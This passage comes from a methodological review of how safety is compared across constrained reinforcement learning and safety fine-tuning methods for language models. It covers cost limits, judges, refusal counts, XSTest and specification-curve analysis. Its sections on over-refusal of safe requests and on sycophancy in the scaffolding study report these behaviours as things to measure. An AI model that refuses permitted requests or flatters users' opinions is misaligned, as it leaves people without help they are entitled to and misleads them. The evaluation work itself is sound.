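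A practitioner who has to train a warehouse robot must choose a method even if the evidence is incomplete, but choosing one takes less evidence than ranking them all. A few runs are enough to rule out FOCOPS for a walking robot. If two methods are so similar that 50 runs can't separate their average returns, picking the wrong one loses little return. The same reasoning doesn't apply to rare safety failures, which may be serious and which 50 runs may miss. A practitioner should therefore use the benchmark to make a shortlist, then test the shortlisted methods on the actual task and examine the policy that will be deployed.

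Large comparisons have also become faster to run. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation, with ten seeds per method and level, in two weeks on one H100 processor. At that rate, 1,000 seeds per method and level would take almost four years on one processor, or two weeks on 100. Few academic groups could do this, but a large company could. A comparison this large is still impractical with slower simulators or real robots.

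### Keeping return and cost separate

All the rankings above come from testing each method at one limit. Since the best method can change with the limit, an evaluator may prefer to show the whole trade-off between return and cost.

The simplest way to compare methods is to plot each one's return against its cost at several cost limits. Readers can then see which method has the highest return at the limit they need, which no single score can show. But 24 levels require 24 plots, and readers may struggle to draw an overall conclusion from them. Running the experiments at several limits also takes more compute.

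#### Area under the return across limits

A single number can summarise such a curve as the average return over a range of limits from $d_1$ to $d_2$:

$$A=\frac{1}{d_2-d_1}\int_{d_1}^{d_2}R(d)\,\mathrm{d}d$$

Let $R(d)$ be the return of the method trained for limit $d$. If straight lines join the results at limits of 15, 25 and 35, the area under them, divided by the width of the range, is a quarter of $R(15)+2R(25)+R(35)$. Suppose method S has returns of 30, 34 and 36 at these limits, and method T has 20, 36 and 40.

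| Method | Limit 15 | Limit 25 | Limit 35 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30 | 34 | 36 | 33.5 |
| T | 20 | 36 | 40 | 33.0 |

S has the higher average because it loses less return at the strictest limit, but T is better at the other two. The average suits a user who considers all limits in the range equally likely. T is the better choice for a user whose limit is 25.

The evaluator must also decide what $R(d)$ should be if the method breaks the limit. Setting it to zero penalizes the violation on tasks with positive returns but rewards it on tasks where every return is negative. The return of a policy that does nothing is a better choice if that policy is feasible.

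#### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is a common measure for problems with several objectives. With return and cost, it is the area of the region that a method's results cover, measured from a reference point with a low return $r_0$ and a high cost $c_0$. A result covers every combination that has no more return and no less cost. In formula form,

$$H=\int_{0}^{c_0}\max\big(R^{*}(c)-r_0,\;0\big)\,\mathrm{d}c,$$

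where $R^{*}(c)$ is the highest return the method achieved with a cost of at most $c$. Where the method has no result with a cost that low, the integrand is zero.

The reference point can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose method U achieves a return of 20 at a cost of 10 and a return of 28 at a cost of 25, while method V achieves a return of 24 at a cost of 15 and a return of 34 at a cost of 30.

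| Reference return | Reference cost | U | V | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 440 | 360 | U |
| 0 | 60 | 1,280 | 1,380 | V |
| −30 | 60 | 2,780 | 2,730 | U |

Raising the reference cost from 30 to 60 gives more weight to V's high return at a cost of 30. Lowering the reference return then favours U again, because U has a result at a cost of 10 and so covers a wider range of costs. Before the results are available, the evaluator should set the reference cost to the highest limit that any intended user would accept, and the reference return to that of a policy that does nothing.

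Even with a sensible reference point, hypervolume doesn't measure whether a method obeys the limit it was given. If a method trained for a limit of 15 ends with a cost of 24, hypervolume still includes the result at 24, and the score doesn't show that a user who asked for 15 would have received an unsafe policy. The average over limits penalises this, so it suits methods that are supposed to follow a limit. Hypervolume is more useful for measuring which trade-offs a method can reach, for example with a fixed penalty whose weight the designer varies.

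Hypervolume also never decreases when results are added, so a method trained at ten limits has an advantage over one trained at three, and a single lucky run can raise the score. A fair comparison uses the same number of limits and runs for every method, and each point should be the average over runs rather than the best run.

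## Comparing constrained fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have a person or another model judge the harm in each of a language model's answers, because a program can't count harm as simply as a simulator counts a robot's collisions. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods therefore depend on the judge, as well as on the choices that affect comparisons of robot controllers, such as the constraint threshold and the number of training runs.

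### A cost limit without a unit

Safe RLHF, the usual baseline, trains a language model to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The reward model $r$ scores helpfulness, the cost model $c$ scores harmfulness, and $d$ is the cost limit, usually 0. $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on this drift. Without this penalty, the model tends to learn to produce answers that score well but read badly.

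In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. A limit on $c$ has no such meaning, because cost models learn mainly from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the more harmful one, and training fits the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1\text{ is more harmful than }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2))}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two costs. It predicts that annotators will pick $y_1$ 73% of the time when the costs are 1.2 and 0.2, and also when they are 6.2 and 5.2. Adding a constant to every cost, or a different constant for each prompt, leaves all the predictions unchanged but can change whether a method meets the limit.

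Safe RLHF reduces this freedom by also using labels for single answers. Its cost model learns to score harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below 0. Even so, an average of 0 could come from ten borderline answers, or from nine answers at −1 and one at 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) still uses a limit of 0 in its main experiments, although it trains its cost model on comparisons alone, which doesn't place the boundary between harmful and harmless answers at 0.

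A cost model can also rank answers correctly and still get their average cost wrong. Suppose three answers have true costs of −2, −1 and 6, and the cost model gives them −2, −1 and 1. The average falls from 1 to −0.67, so an unsafe model passes a limit of 0. Li and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry models are prone to this error because they tend to infer symmetric costs when the true costs have a long upper tail. On a robot navigation task with a limit of 20, a policy trained on costs learned in the standard way ended with a true average cost of 27. This error can be measured in a simulator, but not for a language model, whose answers have no true cost to compare against.

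### Average, high-confidence and pointwise constraints

A limit can apply to the average cost, to an upper confidence bound on the average, or to each prompt separately. As with robot controllers, this choice can decide which method passes. A model with nine answers at a cost of −3 and one at 5 has an average of −2.2 and an upper 95% confidence bound of −0.7. It meets a limit of 0 on both measures but fails if the limit applies to each prompt, because one answer exceeds it.

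#### High confidence

HC-RLHF, proposed by Chittepu and colleagues, sets some prompts aside before training. After training, it calculates an upper confidence bound for the average cost on those prompts and returns no model if the bound is above the limit. With the confidence level at 90%, at most 10% of repeated experiments should return a model that breaks the limit. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those set aside, and it applies to the cost model's scores, which may not match real harm. Returning no model counts as safe, so a method could satisfy the guarantee by never returning one. A comparison should therefore report how often each method returns no model.

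To test this guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, starting from the small model Qwen2-1.5B. Every run returned a model, and none broke the limit. By the earlier formula for safe runs, 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% that the guarantee allows. The team didn't repeat the test with Safe RLHF, which might also have passed all 30 times.

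They did vary the cost limit for both methods, with one training run at each limit on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Cost limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF feasible | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF feasible | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An evaluator who tested only the three looser limits would call the methods equally safe. At the two stricter limits, HC-RLHF comes first whatever its helpfulness. A single run per limit is weak evidence, though, and the two methods aim at different targets. HC-RLHF trains under the stricter condition

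$$\bar C+K s\le d,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}}+2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs, $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch, $n$ is the number of prompts in the safety test, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are the usual factors for a confidence bound. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ is about 0.69 at 90% confidence. The safety test itself requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. Most of HC-RLHF's advantage at strict limits could therefore come from aiming well below the limit, which Safe RLHF could also do if its developers lowered the limit it trains on.

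Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers from one trained model of each kind:

| Question for GPT-4 | Prompts | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, on safety-related prompts | 83 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Which is more helpful? | 100 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Which is more harmless? | 100 | 46% | 25% | 29% |

Excluding ties, if the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 19% of the time in the top row, 1% in the middle row and 6% in the bottom row. The clearest lead for a method designed for safety is therefore in helpfulness.

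#### Every sample

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace the single Lagrange multiplier with one for each training prompt. A multiplier rises while its prompt breaks the limit, so difficult prompts get more weight and easy ones get less. A relaxed version lets training loosen the limit for a prompt by an amount $u$ at a price of $\beta u^2$. A small $\beta$ makes exceptions cheap. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty in Safe RLHF.)

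The safety experiment uses no reward or cost model in training. Training starts from a Llama-7B model fine-tuned on 1,000 long answers to ordinary instructions, and minimises drift from that model on harmless prompts. One constraint requires the model to assign a high enough probability to a standard refusal on about 12,000 harmful prompts, and another keeps that refusal unlikely on harmless prompts.

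In the worst 5% of test prompts, the average violation was 0.09 with pointwise constraints and 0.31 with a constraint on the average. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues found that making the average constraint stricter did not help much with the worst cases, and the long tail of large violations remained.

The advantage depended on the training data. In early experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, pointwise constraints changed the results on the training prompts but hardly at all on new ones. Hounie and colleagues report this failure and say they then built a training set from the larger BeaverTails collection. Anyone who saw only the final comparison would overestimate how reliably the method works on new data.

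### One table, several winners

In the main results of Hounie and colleagues, which method ranks first depends on how one reads the table. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of ordinary instructions on which GPT-5.1 preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the starting model's, so 50% means no loss of helpfulness. The refusal rate comes from 600 held-out harmful prompts. The harmless share comes from a different set of prompts and is the share of answers to which a published cost model assigns a cost below 0.

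| Method and setting | Win rate | Refusals | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Safe-DPO, 2 | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
| Safe-DPO, 5 | 32.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| Safe-DPO, 10 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average constraint, −0.32 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, −0.28 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average constraint, −0.24 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
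| Pointwise constraint | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed pointwise, β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed pointwise, β = 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed pointwise, β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Safe-DPO is a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning.

Someone who puts helpfulness first would choose the relaxed version with β = 5, which loses almost nothing against the starting model but gives harmless answers less than half the time. Someone who puts harmlessness first would choose the pointwise constraint. Most users would set a minimum for harmlessness and then take the highest win rate:

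| Required share of harmless answers | Best method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | relaxed pointwise, β = 5 | 49.9% |
| 55% | average constraint, −0.32 | 49.6% |
| 60% | relaxed pointwise, β = 10 | 48.4% |
| 75% | relaxed pointwise, β = 20 | 46.8% |
| 80% or 95% | pointwise constraint | 45.0% |

The average constraint wins only in a narrow range, and its lead there is uncertain. Each win rate comes from 805 prompts, so its standard error is up to about 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between several neighbouring rows.

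Here too, a hard cut-off can let a single prompt decide the ranking. If the rule required a refusal on all 600 harmful prompts, the average-constraint model at −0.24 would rank first because it refused 100.0% of them. The pointwise model refused 599 (99.8%) and would lose despite its higher win rate.

The average constraint sets a limit on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) in the standard refusal. A limit of −0.32 corresponds to a typical probability of 73% per token, and −0.24 to 79%. This small change raised the refusal rate from 39.7% to 100%. Here again the limit has no natural unit, and nobody could have predicted this effect from the limits alone. A comparison at one setting is therefore weak evidence about the method.

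### Stricter constraints with better scores

As with robots, a stricter constraint can't raise the best score a model could reach. But in all three comparisons of constrained fine-tuning described so far, a more constrained method did better on the objective too.

When both answers were safe, HC-RLHF earned a higher reward than Safe RLHF in 70% of cases on Llama-3.2-3B and 92% on Qwen2.5-3B, although it trains under a stricter condition. Pointwise constraints led to less drift than the average constraint, 0.19 against 0.38. Hounie and colleagues attribute this to a single multiplier penalising easy prompts too heavily. That may describe what happened in training, but at the same limit, the best model under an average constraint would drift no more than the pointwise model.

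In the third case, a small test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Safe RLHF's data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

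PPO has higher helpfulness and safety win rates than RLSF, even though only RLSF has a safety constraint. A comparison of just the three constrained methods would not show this.

PPO's average cost is already below 0, the limit in Li and colleagues' general formulation. At that limit the constraint isn't binding, so Safe RLHF should find the same solution as PPO. Instead, Safe RLHF has a much lower cost and a higher reward, 4.05 against PPO's 2.78. PPO was trained on reward alone, so a well-trained version should have reached at least 4.05. The gap suggests that PPO had not finished learning or had unsuitable settings, although chance could also contribute, since Li and colleagues give no intervals for this test.

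These results do not show that the stricter methods are bad, and those methods may be easier to train, which is an advantage. But a paper that attributes a higher reward to the constraint itself has probably measured a difference in optimisation that a better-tuned baseline might remove.

### Scoring a method with its own cost model

Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF and to score most of their results. This treats the two methods equally, but it can't reveal harm that the cost model misses. Training pushes a language model towards answers with low cost scores, including answers whose scores are low by mistake. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the cost model can make the same mistakes on them.

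*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes CS-RLHF, which replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. It also replaces the self-adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards span a range of width $R$, breaking the limit can raise the reward by at most $R$, so a penalty weight of $R/\epsilon$ would keep the best solution's violation within $\epsilon$. In practice, the paper uses a moderate weight chosen by experiment and does not calculate the weight its theorem requires.

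The paper objects on theoretical grounds to training cost models on comparisons, because one of two harmless answers must get the higher cost, which can push that cost above 0. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so 20 answers give 190 comparisons and 20 labels. This argument is weaker for the usual training data, which contain two answers per prompt and so give one comparison and two labels. The comparisons and labels are also compatible in principle, since costs of −5 and −1 rank two harmless answers while keeping both below 0.

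The paper's measurements are more convincing. People and two cost models judged answers to the same 1,000 prompts:

| Answers from | Called safe by CS-RLHF's cost model | Called safe by Safe RLHF's cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 786 | 94 |
| CS-RLHF | 898 | 230 |

CS-RLHF ranks first under both cost models, so the choice of cost model changes the numbers but not the order. When the same cost model is applied to both methods, CS-RLHF leads by 112 or 136 safe answers, depending on which one is used. If each method's developers had published only the results from their own cost model, CS-RLHF would seem to lead by 898 safe answers to 94.

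Human reviewers confirmed that 714 of the 786 Safe RLHF answers in the top row were safe. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 86 answers that the reviewers also considered safe, so it rejected at least 628 safe ones. Keywords may explain some of these rejections. For example, when a prompt asked how a character in a book could pick a lock, the cost model rated as unsafe an answer that recommended calling a locksmith.

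A badly placed zero could also explain why this cost model rejects many safe answers, but its ordering of answers seems poor as well. If it ordered answers well and only drew the boundary too strictly, the few it accepts should be unusually safe. Reviewers instead found 8 of its 94 accepted answers unsafe (9%), about the same share as for the other cost model.

#### How ties count

The same paper reports human comparisons on 1,172 prompts from its own test set. The comparisons were against Safe RLHF, SACPO (which aligns a model for helpfulness and safety in separate steps), and a SACPO variant called P-SACPO. The paper counts a tie as half a win.

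| CS-RLHF against | Measure | Wins, losses, ties | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | helpfulness | 602, 503, 67 | 54% | 54% |
| SACPO | helpfulness | 695, 461, 16 | 60% | 60% |
| P-SACPO | helpfulness | 432, 258, 482 | 57% | 63% |
| Safe RLHF | harmlessness | 677, 455, 40 | 59% | 60% |
| SACPO | harmlessness | 554, 509, 109 | 52% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | harmlessness | 127, 97, 948 | 51% | 57% |

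The last column is this reference's own calculation. On both measures, P-SACPO looks like a stronger opponent than SACPO if ties count as half, but a weaker one if ties are left out. Neither rule is wrong, but including ties is more useful to someone who wants to know how often the choice of model will matter. On harmlessness, ties make up 81% of the comparisons with P-SACPO.

### Changing the judge

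*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* scores the same answers twice, once with a published pair of reward and cost models and once with GPT-4o-mini, which rates helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. The paper tests the methods on Llama-3.2-3B with 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails. The methods include Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and several that leave the language model unchanged and steer it while it writes. In the most successful of these, Best-of-N, the model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

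Safe RLHF ranked first whether the judge was the reward and cost models or GPT-4o-mini, but the order below it was less stable. Best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless according to the reward and cost models, while the two were only comparable according to GPT-4o-mini. The choice of judge mattered more when measuring the effect of the safety penalty $\lambda$. Under the cost model, Best-of-N's answers were very harmful without a penalty and much safer with $\lambda=0.6$, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed between $\lambda=0$, 0.6 and 2.

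One explanation is that GPT-4o-mini did not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Across methods and settings, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The paper therefore recommends the reward and cost models for measuring the trade-off. But less correlated scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and Best-of-N selects its answers with similar models, trained on data from the same research group. Human ratings of a sample of answers would help determine which scores are more accurate.

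SafeDPO's standing also varies between papers. It is competitive in this comparison but loses badly on helpfulness in Hounie and colleagues' results, with win rates between 15.7% and 32.3%. The two experiments used different starting models, training data and helpfulness prompts, so we can't tell from the disagreement which assessment is fairer. A claim to outperform SafeDPO therefore means little without details of how the researchers trained it.

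#### Rewording the instructions

Changing only the judge's instructions can also change a ranking. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected answers from six finished language models to 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, judged all the answers under 12 sets of instructions that used the same definition of harm. Half of the sets asked the judge to check each claim separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of all 12 sets also gave the judge the role of a safety expert.

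The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the judge's role moved this share by 20.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer than GLM-5 under nine of the 12 instructions, GLM-5 ranked higher under two, and the models tied under one. When Zhang resampled the requests, their order changed between instructions in 84% of the samples.

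DeepSeek V3 was always last. MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 changed places in 52% of the samples, so only the last place is secure, although Zhang also describes MiniMax M2's first place as stable. Using three different judge models further reduced the average agreement between rankings, from 0.89 to 0.74, where 1 means identical orders.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests. They make up a quarter of the set, and their harmful share varied by 39.6 points between instructions. This alone moves the overall share by 9.9 points, out of a total variation of about 12 points averaged over the six models. In every other category, the harmful share varied by 5.4 points or less, so an evaluator who cares about violence or cybercrime can expect much steadier results than in the set as a whole.

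Zhang tested finished models from different companies, not the fine-tuning methods in this section. But the pairs that swapped ranks had similar results, and models fine-tuned from the same starting point with similar methods may differ even less.

#### Judging by form

A judge's verdict can also depend on the style of an answer. Zhang cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small style changes raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning methods also change style, so one that teaches a model to add warnings could improve its score without removing the harmful content.

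The refusal rates of Hounie and colleagues are an extreme case of judging answers by their form, because a program counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with one of four phrases, such as "I cannot". By this measure, Safe-DPO at its strictest setting is safer than the average constraint at −0.28, with 74.7% refusals to 70.0%. The cost model ranks them the other way, with 78.6% harmless answers for Safe-DPO and 88.0% for the average constraint. The two measures use different prompts, so the reversal isn't due to the judge alone. But the phrase count favours methods that train on standard refusals, and it leaves out answers that decline in other words or offer safe advice.

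### Small prompt sets and single answers

Even a perfect judge can't tell two methods apart on too few prompts. *Position*, a paper on safety evaluations by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, notes that common sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and some papers use as few as 40 of them. If a model gives harmful answers to 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

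The formula used earlier for training runs also works for prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful response rates of about 50% and 45% requires roughly 1,570 prompts per method. A ten-point difference requires about 390. Testing both methods on the same prompts lowers these numbers if the methods tend to fail on the same ones.

Technical details that papers often omit can matter as much as the prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under six configurations. Five included a system message, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and the attack's success rate in those was between 71% and 85%. In the one without a system message, it was 47%. The configurations also differed in the template for formatting the conversation, the filtering of special characters and the numerical precision. If two papers test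 their methods with different templates, part of the gap between their results may come from the templates.

How a model chooses its words also affects the result. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the model gives the same answer every time. A model that would refuse a prompt in 80% of random samples may refuse it every time under greedy decoding, and the test would then miss the 20% of samples in which it doesn't refuse. Hounie and colleagues sampled at random, as many chat products do, while Zhang's target models answered with the randomness set to zero. For a deployed model that samples, several random answers per prompt give a better estimate of how often users will see a harmful one.

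### Training the same model again

Researchers often fine-tune one model per method and then report uncertainty over prompts only. The results of Hounie and colleagues suggest that this can hide large differences between training runs. Alongside the single figures in the table above, they give averages with a spread for some of the same settings:

| Method and setting | Harmless answers, single figure | Harmless answers, average and spread |
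|---|---|---|
| Safe-DPO, 10 | 78.6% | 47 ± 30% |
| Average constraint, −0.24 | 96.4% | 78 ± 30% |
| Pointwise constraint | 96.6% | 96 ± 2% |
| Relaxed pointwise, β = 20 | 76.6% | 77 ± 2% |

The average and pointwise constraints look equally safe when compared by the single figures, but the pointwise constraint is far more dependable when compared by the averages. The relaxed version and Safe-DPO go from nearly equal to 30 points apart. Hounie and colleagues don't say what the spread measures in this table. If it is the standard deviation over three runs, as in their other experiments, two runs at 96% and one at 43% would produce the figures for the average constraint. A user who trained once would then have a one-in-three chance of getting the unsafe model.

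The drift figures for the average constraint at −0.24 are harder to reconcile. The table with the single figures gives 0.17, and the other gives 5 ± 1. Hounie and colleagues attribute the average constraint's lower win rate to its larger drift. A drift of 5 supports that explanation, but a drift of 0.17 does not, because it is almost the same as the pointwise model's 0.15.

The spreads in their tool-use experiment are clearly defined, with three seeds for each method. The model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that it can't help. On Llama-3.2-1B, the score for asking follow-up questions was 60.2 ± 12.1 with the average constraint and 77.2 ± 0.3 with pointwise constraints. The spread of 12.1 is large enough that a single run with the average constraint could look either competitive with pointwise constraints or far worse.

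The ranking also depended on the starting model and the metric. By average score over the three decisions, the average constraint came sixth of eight methods on Llama-3.2-1B but third on another small model, xLAM-2-1b. Contrastive preference optimisation (also abbreviated CPO, like the robot-control method) came first on Llama-3.2-1B by average score but sixth by accuracy. Hounie and colleagues tuned every method on the Llama model and reused the settings on xLAM, so tuning may explain part of the difference in ranking between the two models.

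Each of these comparisons varies only some of the choices. Chittepu and colleagues changed the limit but trained only once at each limit. The study of Best-of-N changed the judge but not the limit or the seeds of the fine-tuned models. A fuller comparison would train Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, SafeDPO and a pointwise method several times at each of several limits, then apply two or more judges to the same answers. Adding a judge takes far less compute than adding a seed, because each new seed requires more training.

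### Over-refusal as the cost of caution

Over-refusal means declining safe requests, often because they contain an alarming word, as in a question about how to stab a balloon. Tests that use only harmful prompts can't detect it. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, yet it would come first in a ranking based only on refusals.

XSTest measures both sides, with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 that really are. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports human judgements of two methods on it:

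| Method | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 of 250 | 179 of 200 |
| CS-RLHF | 225 of 250 | 191 of 200 |

CS-RLHF refused 12 more of the unsafe prompts than the other method and four fewer of the safe ones. The difference of four is too small to mean anything, but the results give no sign that CS-RLHF became safer by refusing more safe prompts. Both methods still refused about a tenth of the safe prompts.

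The results depend heavily on which cost model is used as judge. Judged by Safe RLHF's own cost model, only 18 of Safe RLHF's responses to the 250 safe prompts were correct, compared with 221 when people judged them. A developer who relied on that cost model would think the language model was failing on almost all safe requests, and might retrain it to fix a problem that human evaluators did not find. Using such a cost model in training could also make over-refusal worse, because it penalises harmless answers that contain sensitive words.

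General helpfulness tests can miss refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous. Hounie and colleagues measured win rates on ordinary instructions, which include few such requests, so a model could keep a win rate near 50% and still refuse a chemistry student's question about explosives. Their constraint against refusing safe prompts used the same kind of instructions. Training and testing on borderline safe requests would be a harder check.

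Beyer and colleagues consider XSTest too small for reliable comparisons, while some larger sets are too easy or contain requests that a model might reasonably refuse. They recommend extending XSTest or using CoCoNot, which has 1,306 similar prompts. Measuring over-refusal takes little compute because it requires only one answer per prompt and no attack. An evaluator can treat the share of safe requests refused as another constraint with its own limit, such as 5%, and rank only the methods that meet both limits by helpfulness. Neither method in the XSTest table would meet a 5% limit.

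## What to report when claiming that one method is safer

Readers can check a claim that one method is safer than another only if its authors state the choices behind it. The order below lets readers first see whether the claim matters to them, then check it step by step.

1. The claim and its intended use. Someone choosing a method to train on a new robot needs different evidence from someone deploying a policy that already exists.
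2. The cost limits, the reason for each, and the cost of a method trained without a constraint. Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether the limit tested anything.
3. The rule for calling a result safe, including any tolerance, and when the authors fixed it. Costs often end close to the limit, so authors who choose the rule afterwards can sometimes choose the winner.
4. The reference values for scaling returns and costs. Other researchers need them to add a method without changing the existing scores.
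5. The number of training runs, the tuning budget for each method, and every failed run. A method can look better because its developers tuned it for longer or left out the runs that went wrong.
6. The return and cost on each task, with intervals. An average can hide a task on which the method is dangerous.
7. The combined ranking, if there is one, and its rule. Different rules can put different methods first on the same results.
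8. The results of every run, in a file that anyone can download. Readers can then apply their own rule without repeating the training.

For language models, authors should also report the judge and its exact instructions, the answer format and the sampling settings. Their raw data should include the models' answers so that other researchers can score them with a different judge.

### Specification-curve analysis

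Specification-curve analysis shows how much the evaluation choices matter by computing the result under every defensible combination of them. Only listing the choices doesn't show this. Other fields developed the analysis after many published findings failed to replicate.

The analyst first lists the decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, with the options for each. If there are $K$ decisions and decision $k$ has $m_k$ options, the number of combinations, called specifications, is

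$$N=m_1\times m_2\times\dots\times m_K.$$

The analyst computes the result under each specification, sorts the results by size and plots them above a grid showing which options produced each one. The share of specifications that support the conclusion is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{the conclusion holds under specification } s].$$

$S$ is not the probability that the conclusion is true, because every specification uses the same data. If the training runs favoured one method by luck, most specifications will favour it too. The grid is often more useful than $S$ because it shows which decision changes the result. Changing how the runs are scored requires no new training, but changing the cost limit or the training settings does.

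### A pre-registered example

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used this analysis to test whether scaffolds change how safe language models appear. A scaffold is software that controls how a model works through a task. The study compares scaffolds and finished models rather than training methods, but it involved many of the same choices.

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, all in their February 2026 versions. They answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model can use simple tools before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness,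 refusals and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's opinions). The main analysis covers 60,112 answers.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring method, the statistical model and a margin of 2 percentage points within which a difference would count as negligible. The paper lists departures from this plan, such as a sixth model, a different statistical model and a cap on answer length that was mistakenly set too low, so readers can judge each one.

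The main specification curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. One set of models leaves out Opus 4.6, which helped build the testing software.

| Scaffold | Change in safe answers (95% interval) | Specifications with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | 18 of 18 |
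| Multi-agent | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | 15 of 18 |
| ReAct | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | 12 of 18 |

A wider analysis varied nine decisions on five models, giving 384 specifications. Of the 256 that include map-reduce, 233 (91%) show a significant decrease in safety, so that finding is robust on these benchmarks. The multi-agent finding is not robust, because the main analysis shows a small decrease but 74.2% of the specifications in the wider analysis show a significant improvement.

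Counting significant results can mislead, as the ReAct result shows. Two thirds of the 18 specifications give a significant effect, yet the main estimate is well within the margin that Gringras had defined as negligible. With this many answers, even tiny differences become significant. Counting the specifications in which the effect exceeds the margin would be more informative.

Deciding how to handle unreadable answers is like deciding how to handle failed training runs. On the multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out.

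#### The effect of answer format

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five of the models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered the share of correct answers by 9.2 points. The format also changed the order of the models on sycophancy:

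| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

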